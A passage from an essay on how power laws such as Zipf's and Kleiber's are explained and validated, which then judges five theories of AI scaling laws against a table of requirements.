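The computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher collected many such mechanisms in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* (2004). His survey is about how often different values occur, as in Zipf's law, which several theories of language-model loss start from. Zipf's law alone has at least three explanations, including one from Benoit Mandelbrot and a later one from Herbert Simon. Mandelbrot derived it by assuming that a language conveys as much information as possible for the effort of using its words. In 1955 Simon derived it by assuming that writers are more likely to reuse a word the more often it has already appeared.

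The psychologist George Miller showed that neither assumption is necessary. Suppose a monkey hits the space bar with probability q and each of n letters with probability (1 − q)/n. A particular word of c letters then has the probability

q·((1 − q)/n)^c

There are n^c words of that length, so the rank of such a word is roughly n^c. Writing the probability in terms of the rank r gives

q·r^(−1 + log_n(1 − q))

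In random text with 26 letters and a space in every fifth position on average, word frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of −1.07. The text is meaningless, yet the exponent is close to the −1 found for real words. Mitzenmacher concludes that a compelling mechanism for a power law does not rule out other, perhaps simpler ones.

Small changes in a mechanism can also change the form of the law. In D. G. Champernowne's model of incomes, an income doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3 in each period, but it cannot fall below a minimum m. In the long run, the share of people with an income of at least x follows a power law, m/x, for x = m, 2m, 4m and so on. Without the minimum, incomes approach a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of income follows a bell curve. If the bell curve is wide enough, this distribution looks like a straight line on a log-log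 plot over several orders of magnitude. A proof that rules out rival forms therefore has to state details such as the minimum, and someone has to check them.

Mandelbrot and Simon argued for years about whose model correctly explained word frequencies. Mandelbrot called Simon's model circular, and Simon answered that none of Mandelbrot's objections was valid. Data on word frequencies could not settle the dispute because both models had been designed to produce those frequencies.

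If a theory takes the exponent of Zipf's law as a measured input, the exponent's origin matters only when the theory is applied beyond the measured range. It matters there because the mechanism that produces the power law determines whether the law continues to hold in a larger corpus.

The exponent of one third for training time raises the same problem. Fits had given values close to one third before the theory existed, and the exponent stayed the same when its explanation changed, much as the blood-vessel model was kept after its transition was moved. Unlike the change to the blood-vessel model, the new explanation has separate evidence in the growth of the attention scores.

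In a later editorial, *The Future of Power Law Research*, Mitzenmacher argued that the field should move on from observing and modeling power laws to validating the models and controlling the systems they describe. The Internet shows why validation matters. Physicists had explained its structure with a model in which new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. The model implied that the Internet had an "Achilles' heel", a few highly connected nodes whose loss would break it apart. Alderson, Doyle and Willinger (2019), in *Lessons from "A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet's router-level topology"*, recall that this claim caused considerable confusion among network engineers and led to closer scrutiny of the model. Two networks can have the same number of links at each node and still react differently to the loss of a node, depending on how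 the links are arranged. Engineers who want to protect the network therefore need the right mechanism as well as the right power law.

### Relying on a law without a derivation

There is a good case that these requirements are too strict. Kepler published his third law in 1619, and astronomers had no derivation of it from gravity until Newton's *Principia* in 1687, but the law was just as accurate without one.

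Kleiber's law is useful too, and doctors, nutritionists and ecologists use it even though its exponent is disputed and its line on a log-log plot is not quite straight. White and colleagues (2019) write that body mass alone explains more than 94% of the variation in metabolic rate among species of birds and mammals. *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, a 2022 review that rejects a universal exponent, still describes predictions from body size as often remarkably accurate. In its usual form, which gives 3.4 watts for a one-kilogram animal, the law stays within 40% of Kolokotrones and colleagues' curve from the mouse to the elephant, a range over which metabolic rate grows more than 10,000-fold. *The Possible Role of Body Temperature in Modulating Brain and Body Sizes* (2022) also suggests that the 3/4 exponent, though not universal, may be reasonably accurate for larger mammals.

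A derivation can predict less accurately than a fit. Kolokotrones and colleagues left the orca and the Asian elephant out of their quadratic fit, and the curve predicted the metabolic rates of both well. No theory supported this extrapolation, while the blood-vessel model, which was derived from theory, had the wrong curvature. The model simplified real blood vessels in many ways, and nobody knew in advance which simplifications would matter. Theories of neural networks also simplify heavily, for example by replacing a transformer with a single softmax layer. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss without relying on such a theory.

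A record of successful forecasts is therefore evidence, and a derivation from doubtful premises should not outweigh it. But a record supports new forecasts only if they resemble the old ones. The quadratic curve also implies that above about 100 tonnes, roughly the size of a blue whale, metabolic rate must increase by a larger percentage than mass. Kolokotrones and colleagues suggest that this might limit animal size, but they caution that data on large animals are scarce. No larger animals exist, so no record of forecasts can settle the question.

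Mitzenmacher makes a similar point about computer files. A power law and a log-normal may fit today's file sizes equally well but predict very different numbers of huge files in the future. A company predicting the loss of a model ten times larger, trained the same way, has little need for a derivation. But someone who extends the curve by a factor of a million, or expects it to hold under a new training method, has no comparable record to rely on.

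A derivation that fails to meet the requirements adds little to whatever support the law has from its forecasts, but it does not reduce that support.

### Five arguments about AI

The table shows how the list applies to the scale invariance argument, Cagnetta and colleagues' theory based on text statistics, Liu and Gore's proposal of universal exponents, the power law for repeated attempts at a task, and Kortum's model of research as a search.

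| Requirement | Scale invariance | Text statistics | Universal exponents | Repeated attempts | Research as a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testable premises | No: equivalent to the power law | Mostly: correlations come from counting, entropies from trained models | Partly: researchers can measure near-ties, but only in trained models | Yes: success rates on single problems, at high cost | Not yet: nobody has measured the distribution of ideas |
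| No rival forms | Yes, for continuous functions | Yes, if both inputs are power laws | Partly: the depth law lacks a first-principles derivation | Yes, if success rates have a power-law tail | Yes, if ideas have a Pareto tail |
| Computed exponent | No: allows any value | Yes: 0.185 and 0.141 for two corpora | Yes: 1/3 for training time | Yes, from the tail of the success rates | No: θ is unknown |
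| Stated range | No | Partly: gives the points of change, but at untested scales | Partly: fails without near-ties or once the scores stop growing | Yes: ends at the hardest solvable problem | Partly: ends at the best possible technique, wherever that is |
| New prediction | No | Yes: the scaling collapse, with one exception | Partly: growth of attention scores, but similar fits came first | Partly: the tail near zero, found after the power law | No |
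| Link to capability | No | No: loss only | No: loss only | Partly: counts solved problems | No: covers only the level of a technique |

The "yes" for text statistics in the second row is reasonable even though the theory needs two power laws as inputs to derive another, because every derivation needs a starting point. Taylor, for example, did not derive the equations of gas motion. Starting points count in a theory's favor when researchers can check them separately, which is why the scale-invariance argument gets a worse verdict in the first row, although its proof is the most complete of the five.

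The "yes" for text statistics on new predictions is also open to dispute. It will be too generous if larger corpora produce more exceptions to the scaling collapse, as the LLaMA-style models were.

The result for repeated attempts comes closest to a derivation for capability because it concerns success on actual tasks. However, it describes only how success on a fixed set of problems changes with the number of attempts by a trained model. Turning it into a law for training compute would require knowing how the whole distribution of success rates shifts as models grow, especially for the problems they almost never solve. The theories of loss lack an established relation between loss and success. Researchers would need to fit that relation on some tasks, then confirm it on other tasks with larger models.
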